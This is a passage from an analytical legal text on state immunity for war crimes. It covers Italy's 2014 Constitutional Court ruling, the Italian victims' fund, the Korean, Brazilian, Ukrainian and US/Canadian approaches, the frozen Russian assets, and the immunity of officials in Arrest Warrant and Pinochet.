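Italy at first obeyed the 2012 judgment. The Court of Cassation, which had refused Germany immunity in Ferrini's case, reversed its position. In January 2013 Parliament passed a law whose Article 3 required judges to decline jurisdiction whenever the International Court had ruled it out, and allowed final judgments to be reopened. In January 2014 a court in Florence asked the Constitutional Court whether this was constitutional. Italyspractice's *CC Judgment 238/2014*, an English translation of the Constitutional Court's ruling, describes the three claims before the Florence court. One came from a man whom German forces had deported to Mauthausen in June 1944, another from a man they had taken from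 a hospital in Verona to forced labour, and the third from the heirs of a man who died in a camp at Kahla in Thuringia.

The government's lawyers asked the Constitutional Court to dismiss the case. They argued that it could not review a customary rule older than the 1948 Constitution, and that Article 94 of the UN Charter required Italy to comply with the International Court. The Constitutional Court ruled against them on 22 October 2014.

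The Constitutional Court began by accepting the International Court's account of customary law, which neither the government nor any Italian judge could second-guess. It therefore asked whether the rule of immunity had become part of Italian law, rather than claiming that international law contained an exception for war crimes.

Article 10 of the Constitution requires Italian law to conform to generally recognised international rules, so customary international law enters it automatically, with constitutional rank. But the Constitutional Court had long held that no outside rule can enter if it violates the Constitution's supreme principles or inalienable human rights. Italian lawyers call these barriers counter-limits (*controlimiti*). The Constitution lets Italy limit its sovereignty for the sake of international cooperation, and the counter-limits restrict how far it can do so. The Court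 developed the doctrine mainly in cases about European Community law.

The principles at stake were in Article 2 of the Italian Constitution, which protects inviolable human rights, including human dignity, and Article 24, which lets everyone go to court to defend their rights. The Constitutional Court treated the two as inseparable because little seemed to remain of a right that nobody could invoke before a judge. Cançado Trindade had made a similar claim about international law without persuading his colleagues that states had accepted it, but the Italian court could base the claim on the text of its constitution.

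In 1992 the Constitutional Court had allowed immunity to restrict the right to a judge, but only for an overriding public interest and after a rigorous assessment of each case. Here the victims would lose the right entirely, since both Germany and the International Court had acknowledged that they might have no other judicial remedy. The Constitutional Court found no public interest that justified this loss. It reasoned that immunity protected a state's sovereign functions, and that deportation, slave labour and massacres were not a lawful exercise of those functions.

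The rule of immunity had therefore never entered Italian law for claims over war crimes and crimes against humanity. The Constitutional Court rejected the direct challenge to the rule as unfounded because there was no Italian rule to strike down. It did strike down Article 3 of the 2013 law and part of the provision that gave effect to the UN Charter in Italy. The Charter provision lost effect only to the extent that it required Italian judges to obey the 2012 judgment, and every other duty under the Charter remained in force.

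The discussion of public interests is the weakest part of the judgment. Italy had an obvious interest in obeying the UN's principal court, and the Constitutional Court barely explained why the victims' access to a judge outweighed it. The Constitutional Court's description of sovereign functions is also hard to reconcile with its opening promise to accept the International Court's reading of custom, under which the crimes were sovereign acts. The Italian judges could refuse to protect such acts under their own constitution, but they wrote partly as if immunity had never been meant to cover them.

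### Changing the law by breaking it

The Constitutional Court hoped that its ruling would contribute to a "desirable" evolution of international law, as the early Italian and Belgian rulings on commercial acts had done. For the law to evolve this way, someone has to depart from the existing rule first, and it is more respectable for a supreme court to do so with full reasons than for a government to ignore a judgment.

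It also cited a 2008 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice annulled a regulation that froze the assets of people on a UN list of terrorism suspects, because they had no effective way to challenge their listing. In 2009 the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review requests for removal from the list. This is decent evidence that a court can improve an international system by refusing to cooperate with it. But the Security Council could change its procedure with one resolution, whereas a customary rule changes only when many states change what they do and what they accept as law.

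On this point the 2014 judgment is a weaker precedent than the Court of Cassation's 2004 Ferrini ruling, which held that international law itself allowed the claims. The Constitutional Court accepted that international law required immunity but refused to apply that rule. Governments that want to change the rule can copy the result, but they will need a different legal argument. Courts in South Korea and Brazil have since refused foreign states immunity for wartime crimes, so Italy is no longer as isolated as it was in 2012.

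The main objection is that Italy did not comply with a binding judgment. Article 94 of the Charter has no exception for national constitutions, and under international law a state cannot use its own laws to excuse a breach. The Constitutional Court did not dispute this. It said that its ruling did not affect the validity of the Charter obligation itself.

Russia's Constitutional Court soon used the same reasoning for a worse purpose. In July 2015 it cited judgment 238/2014, among other foreign rulings, when it held that Russia could refuse to carry out judgments of the European Court of Human Rights that conflicted with the Russian Constitution. In January 2017 it excused the government from paying about 1.9 billion euros to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia might well have done the same without the Italian example. The Italian court was protecting individuals against states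 and the Russian court was doing the reverse, but it is hard to allow one and forbid the other under a rule that lets each constitutional court decide which judgments to obey.

### New lawsuits and threatened auctions

Germany counted at least 25 new cases against it in Italy after the 2014 judgment, and courts had decided claims over Germany's wartime conduct in at least 15 proceedings, according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court suspends the proceedings in the case pending notification* (2024). Claimants then tried to collect, but the Constitutional Court had not ruled on the separate immunity that protects state property from seizure, because the Florence court had asked only about its power to hear the claims.

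Dawn's *Germany takes Italy to UN court again over Nazi compensation claims* reported that Italian courts were trying to seize German state property in Rome in two cases. Some of the buildings housed German cultural, archaeological, historical and educational institutions. A court planned to decide by 25 May 2022 whether to force a sale.

On 29 April 2022 Germany took Italy to the International Court again under the same 1957 treaty. It asked for a declaration that Italy was still violating Germany's immunity, an end to the lawsuits, and guarantees that Italy would not allow more. It also asked the Court to stop any auction while the case was pending.

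Within a day, on 30 April, Italy's government published a decree that ended all enforcement proceedings against Germany over Nazi crimes and set up an Italian-financed fund to pay the victims. Marta Cartabia, one of the constitutional judges who had decided the 2014 case, was by then minister of justice. The online newspaper Terzogiornale suspected that the two governments had coordinated their moves. According to EAPIL's *Jurisdictional Immunities*, Germany withdrew its request for interim measures a few days later and told the Court that the decree addressed its "central concern".

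### The fund

Article 43 of the decree covers war crimes and crimes against humanity that German forces committed in Italy, or against Italian citizens anywhere, between 1 September 1939 and 8 May 1945. Claimants must still sue and obtain a final judgment that fixes their damages, then apply to the finance ministry for payment. Payment ends all their rights connected with the claim.

Claimants who had not yet sued originally had 30 days to do so. Parliament extended this to 180 days, according to a bill in the Senato della Repubblica, the upper house. The ministry's *Decreto 28 giugno 2023* (2023), which sets the conditions of access, accepts people who sued by 28 June 2023. Article 43 causes a longer delay by requiring a final judgment, whereas Italian judgments are normally enforceable after the first instance, even if the loser appeals. In *Aspetti processuali dell'art. 43 del decreto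 legge 36/2022*, the law professor Cristina Asprella lists this requirement among the new obstacles to full compensation, along with the short deadline and the end of enforcement proceedings.

Miriam Iappelli, the Rome judge handling the case over the German buildings, asked the Constitutional Court whether the government could end it. Terzogiornale reported, with some bitterness, that the state's lawyers had intervened against the victims "in a spirit of institutional collaboration". The Constitutional Court upheld the decree in July 2023, in judgment 159/2023. Its 2014 ruling had protected the victims' right to obtain a judgment, and the fund gave them another way to collect what a judgment awarded. The court could therefore let Italy protect German property without reversing itself.

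That reasoning depends on the fund being able to pay. The judge Franco De Stefano (2024), in *Crimini di guerra ed esecuzione civile*, argues that how well victims are protected depends directly on what the legal system gives someone who already holds an award. According to a briefing by the Senato della Repubblica, the fund's original budget was 20 million euros for 2023 and about 11.8 million for each of the next three years, or roughly 55 million in total. The ministry's decree raised the later amounts to almost 13.7 million a year, bringing the total to about 61 million.

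The claims far exceed the budget. According to Blitz Quotidiano's *Eccidio nazista di Sant'Anna di Stazzema*, 92 survivors and heirs of the massacre at Sant'Anna di Stazzema in Tuscany decided in 2022 to seek 118 million euros. That is more than twice the original budget for the whole country. Merlo (2025) reports an estimate of 800 million euros for more than a thousand pending cases, about thirteen times the enlarged budget. Awards also vary widely from judge to judge because the law does not specify how to calculate them, even for different degrees of kinship with the victim.

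The fund is paying some people, but there appears to be no published total. The ministry has granted compensation to relatives of deportees, and a lawyer in these cases called the results clearly positive, according to Zazoom's *Giustizia per i familiari* (2026), a summary of a newspaper report. One lawyer's impression is weak evidence about a thousand cases. Shortly before, a court in Florence had awarded 1.18 million euros to the family of a man who lost his wife, two children and mother at Sant'Anna. The claimant, now 79, is the man's son from a later marriage, according to Jüdische Allgemeine's *Sant'Anna di Stazzema* (2026). This award equals about a twelfth of the fund's budget for 2026, the last year the decree funds. The opposition Democratic Party wants to refinance the fund, as Zazoom's *Eccidio SAnna* (2026) notes.

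### Who is the defendant?

Since Italy now pays, its government has a financial interest in defeating the claims. The Court of Cassation has tried to separate the roles of payer and defendant, holding in orders 23669/2025 and 460/2026 that victims can collect only from the fund but that Germany remains the defendant. Heirs of people killed at Civitella and Vallucciole brought the later case. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Nazi crimes, Ristori Fund pays but Germany can intervene*, claimants must notify the Italian state's lawyers of a lawsuit, but the ministry has no right to join the case in support of Germany.

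In practice, Italy has still opposed claimants in court. Zazoom's *L' Italia ostacola i risarcimenti agli eredi degli internati nei lager* (2026) describes a case in which Germany did not appear, but the Italian state appealed against awards to the heirs of deported soldiers and lost. Because the fund pays only on final judgments, even an unsuccessful appeal delays payment.

The arrangement suits Germany reasonably well, which explains why it asked the International Court to suspend its case against Italy. The International Court of Justice's *Questions of Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2024), an order of 17 December 2024, granted the request, which Italy did not oppose. The deadline of 12 August 2027 for Italy's written defence, set in 2023, no longer applies. Germany expected the remaining Italian proceedings to confirm that Italy's new legal framework complied with international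 law, in which case the two states might drop the dispute. The case was still on the Court's list in August 2025, when 39 Essex Chambers' *Loretta Malintoppi Appointed Judge Ad Hoc of the International Court of Justice* (2025) announced a new judge for it.

The legal dispute continues, however. Völkerrechtsblog's *From Rome with Love* divides Germany's six original requests into three about its property, which the Italian legislation has made obsolete, and three about the lawsuits, which remain open. By insisting that Germany is the proper defendant, the Court of Cassation continues the conduct that the International Court condemned in 2012, even though Italy now pays the awards. Germany seems prepared to tolerate this as long as nobody seizes its buildings.

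### When the victims' own state pays

If Norland's government paid Tomas for his two years in Vessia's shell factory, Vessia would still have no reason to treat the next welder better. Many countries already compensate victims of violent crime from public funds, usually because the offender is unknown or has no money. Neither reason applies to Germany. An insurer that pays for damage can normally claim the money back from whoever caused it, but Italy shows no sign of asking Germany to reimburse it. Terzogiornale objects that a state can now commit crimes and the worst it risks is that someone else will pay. It suggests that Egypt would like the same treatment over Giulio Regeni, an Italian student murdered in Cairo in 2016.

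The best defence of the fund is that Italy itself owed the victims something, because it had signed away its citizens' claims in the settlements of 1947 and 1961. Caroli notes in *Sollevata la questione di costituzionalità* that Article 43 describes the fund as continuing a 1961 agreement with Germany. A government that settles its citizens' claims cheaply for the sake of good relations in fairness owes them the difference. On this view, the fund is Italy's late payment of that debt. The view is harder to accept because Italy also contests the victims' claims.

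As the lawyer Burkhard Hess points out in a comment published by EAPIL, the German law that set up a foundation in 2000 also ended pending lawsuits and sent the claimants to a compensation scheme, and Germany's Constitutional Court upheld it. But German companies and the German state financed that foundation, so at least the country responsible for the forced labour was paying.

Under the Italian procedure, unlike with a simple welfare payment, a court hears each claim against Germany and, if the evidence supports it, finds Germany liable for a named person's death or enslavement. An heir who cares mainly about that finding may not mind which treasury pays. But the procedure does almost nothing to enforce the prohibition against the state that broke it, because Germany loses no money or property.

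The substitute fund does not cover foreigners who rely on foreign judgments, including the Greek claimants from Distomo, whose award dates from 1997. The 2022 decree stopped them from enforcing that award against German property in Italy and gave them nothing in return. *Questions of Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2023), the International Court of Justice order that set the 2027 deadline, records Germany's explanation that the Italian Constitutional Court had not decided whether Italy could end these claimants' enforcement proceedings without offering them access to the fund. Merlo reports that in 2025 the question of their access was before the Court of Cassation.

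## Where immunity was lifted, and why judgments still went unpaid

Italy's Constitutional Court had hoped that foreign judges would follow it, and courts in South Korea, Brazil and Ukraine have since reached the same result, refusing immunity to Japan, Germany and Russia respectively. The United States and Canada have removed immunity by statute for countries they accuse of supporting terrorism. Claimants in these countries had a court, a right to sue and a defendant without immunity, but most have collected little or nothing because they had no order that anyone could execute.

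### The Seoul judgments

In the 1930s and 1940s the Japanese military forced women from Korea and other countries into brothels for its soldiers and called them "comfort women". On 8 January 2021 the Seoul Central District Court ordered Japan to pay twelve victims 100 million won each, then about $90,000. Amnesty International's *South Korea* (2021) quotes the court as holding that immunity could not apply "even if the acts of this case were sovereign acts". The judges reasoned that the norms Japan had broken were peremptory and that the victims had no other remedy. Both arguments had failed before the International Court of Justice in 2012. Japan took no part in the case and did not appeal, so the judgment became final.

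In April 2021 a different panel of the same court dismissed a similar claim by another group. According to ESCR-Net, sixteen women had filed it in 2016 as a last resort, after failing in Japanese and American courts. The panel followed the International Court and granted immunity. It also thought the women had an alternative in a 2015 agreement between the two governments, under which Japan paid for a foundation to support victims.

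The Seoul High Court reversed this decision on 23 November 2023 and awarded each plaintiff the 200 million won she had asked for, about $154,000 according to The Korea Times (2023). Its reasoning was narrower than that of the January 2021 judgment. *Another Blow to the Sovereign Shield* (Mandell, 2024) explains that the court held that a state has no immunity for unlawful acts committed against the forum state's nationals, on the forum state's territory and outside an armed conflict. This did not contradict the International Court's 2012 judgment, which covered only armed forces during a conflict, because Korea was a Japanese colony and not a battlefield when the women were taken. The reasoning is weakest on territory, because recruiters seized or deceived the women in Korea but the army held many of them in China and South-East Asia.

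In April 2025 a court in Cheongju reached the same result and awarded 200 million won to the son of a victim who died in 1998.

### Brazil and Ukraine

In July 1943 a German submarine sank the *Changri-lá*, a fishing boat, off the coast of Rio de Janeiro state and killed its ten crew. Brazil's maritime tribunal did not attribute the sinking to the submarine until 2001, and the victims' relatives then sued Germany. In August 2021 the Supreme Federal Court ruled for them by 6 votes to 5. It relied on Article 4 of the Brazilian Constitution, which makes the prevalence of human rights a principle of the country's foreign relations, and held that foreign states have no immunity for unlawful acts that violate human rights. It later limited this rule to acts on Brazilian territory.

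This ruling conflicts with the 2012 judgment much more directly than the Korean ruling does, because a submarine crew's attack on a boat in wartime is clearly an act of armed forces in an armed conflict. The Brazilian majority answered that the 2012 judgment binds only Germany and Italy. That is correct, but it does not show that the International Court misread customary law.

In April 2022, seven weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's Supreme Court ruled in a lawsuit against Russia by the family of a man who had died in the fighting in eastern Ukraine. Ukrainian law allows such a lawsuit only if the foreign state consents, so judges used to write to the Russian embassy to ask. The Supreme Court held that they no longer had to. It relied on the territorial tort exception and also reasoned that a state which attacks another's sovereignty cannot claim an immunity that rests on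 the equality of sovereigns.

The second reason would let any country at war call its enemy an aggressor and open its courts to claims against it. Ukraine had more than its own accusation to rely on, since 141 states had voted in the UN General Assembly in March 2022 to deplore Russia's aggression. But a national court that adopts the argument needs a way to tell well-founded accusations from unfounded ones, and the Ukrainian judgment does not provide a general test.

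### Whether custom has changed

*Korea's Court Denies Japan's State Immunity Again* (2024) argues that the Korean rulings contribute to a new customary rule under which immunity does not cover serious violations of human rights. The accepted test for such a rule, set out in the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on customary law, is whether the practice is sufficiently widespread, representative and consistent, and whether states accept it as law.

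The practice of four countries, counting Italy, is not widespread among 193 UN members. It is more representative than in 2012, when the only examples came from Italy and Greece. It is not very consistent, because the Korean judges disagreed with one another, and the Commission gives less weight to a state's practice when it varies. Canada's Supreme Court upheld immunity in Kazemi's case in 2014, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld it in 2014 and 2021.

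The evidence of acceptance as law is weaker still. Italy's Constitutional Court agreed that international law required immunity but refused to apply that rule, which is close to the opposite of what the test requires. Brazil's court relied mainly on its own constitution. Only the Korean High Court and the Ukrainian court clearly held that international law itself permitted the claims.

Governments' reactions also matter. Japan summoned the South Korean ambassador after the 2023 ruling, as Daum reported, and Germany has sued Italy twice. Even Moon Jae-in, South Korea's president at the time of the first ruling, admitted he found it somewhat perplexing.

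No new exception has therefore become customary law, but the rulings make it harder to argue that custom clearly forbids one for harm inside the forum state. Judge Gaja called this a grey area in 2012. The Court could then name only Italian and Greek judgments in favour of such claims, but three more supreme or appellate courts have since ruled in their favour. These rulings do not similarly help people like Kazemi, who was harmed entirely abroad, because all three concerned harm at least partly on the forum state's own territory.

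### Removing immunity by statute

A legislature can lift a foreign state's immunity in its own courts without showing that customary international law has changed, although doing so may break international law. The United States created such an exception in 1996 and rewrote it in 2008 as section 1605A of title 28 of the US Code. Claimants can sue for injury or death caused by torture, extrajudicial killing, aircraft sabotage or hostage-taking, or by material support for these acts. The victim or claimant must have been an American national, a member of the US armed forces or a US government worker. The State Department must also have designated the defendant as a state sponsor of terrorism, and the designation must normally still be in force when the lawsuit begins.

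Because of this last condition, the executive decides which victims have a remedy. An American tortured by Iranian officials can sue Iran, but an American tortured by Saudi police cannot use the exception. The same peremptory norm prohibits both acts, but the exception does not depend on the norm's rank. The argument for the condition is that lawsuits against foreign states affect foreign policy, and the condition limits them to governments with which relations are already bad.

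The executive can also bargain with the list. The relatives of the Lockerbie victims lost their first case against Libya in 1996, but the new statute let them sue again. In 2003 Libya agreed to pay up to $10 million for each of the 270 people killed, in instalments that depended partly on the end of sanctions and on its removal from the list. This is probably the greatest success of the American approach. Libya paid because it wanted to trade with the West again, and the lawsuit gave the families a claim that the US government could include in the deal.

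Sudan's victims did worse under a similar deal. American courts had awarded about $10.2 billion over the 1998 bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. In 2020 Sudan paid $335 million to settle these and some other claims, the United States removed it from the list of state sponsors of terrorism, and Congress restored most of its immunity.

Congress passed a further exception in 2016, over President Obama's veto, for terrorist attacks on American soil. It does not require the state to be designated a sponsor of terrorism. In August 2025 a federal judge in New York relied on it when he refused to dismiss claims against Saudi Arabia by families of 11 September victims.

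### Iran v. Canada

In February 2012, the International Court noted that no other country had a law like the American one. Canada enacted a similar one the following month, the Justice for Victims of Terrorism Act. It removes immunity for support of terrorism since 1985, but only for states that the cabinet has listed. The cabinet listed Iran and Syria in September 2012 and removed Syria in December 2025, a year after the fall of Bashar al-Assad.

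Some claimants used the Act to ask Ontario's courts to enforce judgments they had won against Iran in the United States. Others sued Iran directly, including relatives of six people who died when Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020. An Ontario judge held that the shootdown was an act of terrorism and awarded the relatives 107 million Canadian dollars.

Iran sued Canada at the International Court in June 2023, arguing that the Act violates its immunity. Canada had long accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction under Article 36(2). Iran accepted it just before filing, but only for disputes about the immunity of states and their property, so Canada could not use Iran's acceptance to bring claims about the airliner. Canada and three other countries instead sued Iran the next month under a treaty on aviation safety. The Court does not appear to have decided either case.

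If the judges apply the 2012 method, Canada will struggle to win. Its exception covers acts abroad, so the many statutes on territorial torts do not help its case, and only the American law is really comparable. Canada might defend the Act as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful step that a state takes to make another stop breaking the law. But countermeasures should be reversible as far as possible, and a sale of Iranian buildings is hard to reverse.

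A defeat for Canada would not bind the United States. Iran could not easily bring the same case against Washington, which has withdrawn its Article 36(2) declaration and ended the 1955 treaty that Iran used in an earlier dispute.

Iran has also copied the approach it objects to, with a law that lets Iranians sue states that deny Iran immunity. In December 2023 a Tehran court ordered the United States to pay nearly $50 billion for killing General Qasem Soleimani. Neither country intends to pay the judgments of the other's courts.

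### Villa Vigoni and immunity from execution

A claimant who wins still has to find property to enforce the judgment against. The International Court dealt with enforcement in paragraphs 109–120 of its 2012 judgment. Relatives of the Distomo victims had registered a charge over Villa Vigoni, near Lake Como, in June 2007. Italy suspended the charge during the case but did not cancel it, so the Court ruled on whether it was lawful.

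Because immunity from execution is separate from immunity from suit, the Court did not need to ask whether the Greek judgment behind the charge was lawful. It held that claimants can seize a state's property abroad only if at least one of three conditions holds:

- the state uses the property for something other than non-commercial government purposes;
- it has expressly consented to the seizure;
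- it has set the property aside to satisfy the claim.

Villa Vigoni met none of them. It houses a cultural centre that Germany and Italy run under a 1986 agreement, and Italy itself described it as a centre of excellence for cooperation in research, culture and education.

The conditions protect most of what a state is likely to own in a foreign capital, and the 2004 UN convention also treats central bank property as non-commercial. A state that expects lawsuits can move its commercial property elsewhere, as Vessia did with its fertiliser.

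In March 2021, a new panel of the court that had ruled for the Korean claimants refused to allow even the costs of the case to be collected from Japan, reasoning that seizing Japan's property would violate international law. But that June, another judge of the same court ordered Japan to list its assets in South Korea. The victims do not appear to have received anything from Japan under any of the judgments.

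### Awards and collections

American claimants are better able to collect, because Congress has allowed them to seize some property that the US government has frozen. But survivors of a 1997 bombing in Jerusalem, who held a $71.5 million judgment against Iran, failed to seize ancient Persian tablets on loan to the University of Chicago. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the statute they relied on did not remove the tablets' immunity.

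The largest seizure required its own act of Congress. In 1983 a truck bomb killed 241 American service personnel in Beirut, and a court later held Iran responsible. The families and others with judgments against Iran found about $1.75 billion in bonds that Iran's central bank held through a New York account. In 2012 Congress passed a law that identified their case by its docket number and made the bonds available to them. The Supreme Court upheld the law in 2016.

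| Claims | Awarded | Recovered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Iran in US courts, up to mid-2016 | about $56 billion | about $1.75 billion (largest seizure) | 3% |
| Against Sudan in US courts, embassy bombings | about $10.2 billion | $335 million (settlement) | 3% |
| US judgments against Iran, enforced in Canada | about C$1.7 billion | about C$28 million (two buildings) | under 2% |

The $56 billion figure comes from Iran's 2016 application to the International Court, and the total has grown since. It overstates what the victims lost, because about $30 billion of it was punitive damages and Iran rarely appears in these cases to contest the amounts. The seized bonds still covered only about 7 per cent of the compensatory damages.

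Most American victims who have received money got it from a fund that Congress set up in 2015. The fund began with about $1 billion from the French bank BNP Paribas, which had pleaded guilty to breaking sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It allocated about $3.3 billion in its first three rounds. As in Italy, someone other than the responsible state pays, although BNP Paribas, unlike Italian taxpayers, had broken the law.

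Individual lawsuits also make victims compete for the same assets. The first claimants to find an asset may take all of it, leaving nothing for others with equally good judgments.

### Collective claims and the Russian assets

A claims commission avoids this competition by assessing all losses under common rules. The best precedent is the UN Compensation Commission, which the Security Council created in 1991 after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It received about 2.7 million claims and awarded $52.4 billion, roughly 15 per cent of what the claimants had sought. Iraq had paid the whole amount by early 2022. The Council had power over Iraq's oil exports and took a percentage of the revenue, so no claimant had to search for Iraqi property.

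Russia can veto any such resolution about Ukraine, so other states have started to build a compensation system without the Security Council. The first part is the Register of Damage, which has accepted claims since April 2024. It records eligible claims but does not decide how much to award. By early September 2026 it had received almost 190,000 claims and recorded about 58,000 of them, according to the Council of Europe's *Register of Damage for Ukraine opens new categories of claims for compensation*. By late November the total had reached 210,000 in 44 categories, including torture, forced labour and sexual violence (Cunningham, 2026, *Ukrainians counting the cost of war*). A planned special tribunal would separately try individuals for the crime of aggression.

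The second part is an International Claims Commission, which will decide what each claim is worth. Just Security describes it as an independent administrative body within the Council of Europe. States opened its founding treaty for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025, and 39 states and the EU had signed by September 2026. The treaty needs 25 ratifications. *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*, in the Dutch government's treaty database Verdragenbank, lists ratifications by seven states and the EU as of July. The Netherlands ratified on 15 September. h.ua's *Нідерланди ратифікували конвенцію про Міжнародну компенсаційну комісію для України* (2026) then put the total at nine states and the EU, one state more than the Dutch list would suggest.

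The commission also needs enough initial funding before it can start work, and the third part of the system, a compensation fund, does not exist yet (Kyiv Post's *Ireland Joins First 5 Nations to Ratify Ukraine Claims Commission*). Russia has not joined the treaty, so the commission's awards will not bind it. The awards will be a more authoritative record of what Russia owes than Ukraine's own estimate, but they will not make anyone pay. Ukrainian victims had received no compensation by September 2026 (Naiduk 2026, *War compensations for Ukrainians*).

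The obvious source of money is the Russian central bank's reserves, of which EU and G7 countries froze about 260 billion euros (roughly $300 billion) in 2022. Some 210 billion euros of that is in the EU, mostly at Euroclear, a securities depository in Brussels (Xinhua's *Most frozen assets returned to Russia* (2026)). A joint assessment by the World Bank, Ukraine, the EU and the UN put direct damage at $195.1 billion by the end of 2025 and ten-year reconstruction costs at $587.7 billion, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine opens international register of damage for Russian aggression*. The frozen reserves would cover the direct damage but only about half of the reconstruction.

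Governments find it much easier to defend freezing Russia's reserves than confiscating them. A freeze can end when Russia complies, as a countermeasure should, whereas confiscation is final and affects property that international law protects especially strongly. Confiscation might also lead other countries to move their reserves out of Europe. The EU has so far given Ukraine only the proceeds that the frozen reserves generate.

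In 2025 the European Commission proposed that Euroclear lend the EU the cash that had built up from the frozen assets, and that the EU lend it to Ukraine. Ukraine would repay only after receiving reparations from Russia, which would formally keep its claim to the reserves. Belgium feared that it would have to compensate Russia if a court later found the scheme unlawful, and it blocked the plan last winter. EU leaders agreed to borrow 90 billion euros on the markets instead. In August 2026 Sweden, the Netherlands, Spain and Poland asked to reopen the debate (Meduza, *Four EU countries push Brussels to reopen the frozen Russian assets debate*, 2026). A summit in late November ended after 14 hours without agreement even on a further loan of 45 billion euros, and the use of the assets was still in dispute (Eyal, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026).

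Russia's central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow in 2025 for 200 billion euros in losses. On 23 July 2026 the EU changed its sanctions rules so that European courts can forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU, according to Коммерсантъ's *Echos* (2026). The bank has challenged the EU rules. It has also asked a Brussels court to seize documents that might show Euroclear helped write the rules, and the court will hear arguments in February and March 2027 (The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026)).

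The EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said in December that EU members had agreed to keep the assets frozen until Russia pays reparations (Lenta.ru's *Каллас раскрыла договоренность ЕС по российским активам* (2026)). This gives Ukraine and its allies some leverage in peace talks. But if reparations come anywhere near the estimated cost of reconstruction, Russia would pay almost twice as much as it would get back, so it would be better off financially if it abandoned the reserves.

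## Prosecuting officials when their state cannot be sued

A state that owes reparations can keep its property at home or, as Russia might, give up assets that other governments have frozen. Its officials are easier to reach because they travel, retire and sometimes flee, and a court that has an official in custody does not need to find assets. In January 2022 a court in Koblenz sentenced Anwar Raslan, a former Syrian intelligence colonel who had come to Germany as a refugee, to life imprisonment for crimes against humanity at a detention centre in Damascus. State immunity would have prevented his prisoners from suing Syria itself in Germany.

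Criminal law closes only part of the enforcement gap. The state pays nothing when one of its officials goes to prison, and few torturers could afford to compensate their victims. A prosecutor has to be willing to bring the case, and someone has to arrest the suspect. Officials also have their own immunities, which the International Court of Justice expressly left aside when it ruled on Germany's immunity in 2012.

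### Personal and functional immunity

Suppose Norland wants to prosecute two people for enslaving Tomas: the president of Vessia, who approved the scheme, and the army officer who ran the shell factory. While the president is in office, personal immunity prevents Norland from arresting or prosecuting him for any crime, including private crimes and crimes he committed before his election. Only a serving head of state, head of government or foreign minister has this protection in every foreign country, and it ends when they leave office.

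The factory commander has functional immunity, which depends on the act rather than the office. It covers what he did on behalf of Vessia, even after he retires, but not a private crime such as killing his brother-in-law. Once the president leaves office, he too has only functional immunity.

Personal immunity exists so that a state can send its leaders abroad to negotiate without risking their arrest. Functional immunity exists to stop courts from judging a state indirectly by trying its officials for carrying out its policies. That purpose is harder to defend when the policy is slavery, and most of the current dispute is about whether functional immunity still covers international crimes.

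### *Arrest Warrant* and the four routes to trial

The leading case on personal immunity began in April 2000, when a Belgian investigating judge issued a warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The charges of war crimes and crimes against humanity concerned speeches in 1998, before he became minister, that allegedly incited attacks on Tutsi. At the time, Belgian courts could try such crimes wherever they took place, and Belgian law did not recognise immunity for them. The Congo sued Belgium over the warrant.

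In *Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002), the International Court of Justice held by 13 votes to 3 that Belgium had violated the immunity of Yerodia, a serving foreign minister, by issuing and circulating a warrant for him, even though nobody had arrested him. The Court reasoned that a foreign minister has to travel, and that even the risk of arrest could deter one from doing so. It therefore made no difference whether the alleged crimes were official or private, or whether he had committed them before taking office. The Court found no exception for war crimes or crimes against humanity in national laws and judgments. The statutes of international tribunals do exclude immunity, but the Court did not think this showed that an exception existed in national courts.

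The Court insisted that immunity from foreign courts is not impunity. In paragraph 61 it listed four ways in which a foreign minister could still face trial:

1. The minister's own country can prosecute.
2. That country can waive the immunity.
3. After the minister leaves office, another country's courts can try some of the charges.
4. An international criminal court can try even a serving minister if it has jurisdiction.

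The first two routes depend on the suspect's own government, so they are usually available only after a change of power. Chad, for example, waived Hissène Habré's immunity in 2002, twelve years after his overthrow. Under the third, the judgment allows foreign courts to try a former minister for acts before or after the term of office, and for acts during it "in a private capacity". Read literally, this excludes torture or massacres that a minister ordered as government policy. Three judges who accepted Yerodia's immunity, Higgins, Kooijmans and Buergenthal, pointed to the growing view that such crimes are not official acts.

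None of the four routes led to a trial of Yerodia. He had already left the government when the Court ruled, but it still voted 10 to 6 to order Belgium to cancel the warrant, because the warrant had been unlawful from the start. Judge Oda said that Belgium could presumably issue a new one against him as a former minister. Instead, Belgium narrowed its law in 2003 under American pressure. Yerodia became one of the Congo's vice-presidents that year and died in 2019.

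### *Pinochet* and the Torture Convention

Three years before *Arrest Warrant*, the British courts dealt with the case of a former head of state, Augusto Pinochet, who ruled Chile from the coup of 1973 until 1990. Police arrested him in a London hospital in October 1998 after Spain asked for his extradition. The House of Lords first ruled against him by 3 votes to 2, but set that decision aside because one of the judges had links with Amnesty International, which had taken part in the case. In *The Pinochet Case No. 3* (1999), a new panel of seven reached the same result on torture by 6 votes to 1.

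In the House of Lords' *Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis and Others, Ex Parte Pinochet* (1999), Lord Browne-Wilkinson's leading speech relies on the Convention against Torture. As a former head of state, Pinochet kept functional immunity for his official acts. But the Convention defines torture as always involving an official, and it requires each party to prosecute or extradite any suspect it finds. If torture counted as an official function for immunity purposes, every torturer it covers would be immune abroad unless his own government waived immunity, and the Convention's system of worldwide jurisdiction would be almost useless. Browne-Wilkinson concluded that the parties could not have meant to keep functional immunity for torture.

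The prohibition of torture was already peremptory before the Convention, but he doubted that this alone would have removed Pinochet's immunity, because no international tribunal could then punish torture and national courts had no general jurisdiction over it. In his view, Pinochet therefore lost his immunity only on 8 December 1988, when the Convention bound the United Kingdom as well as Chile and Spain.

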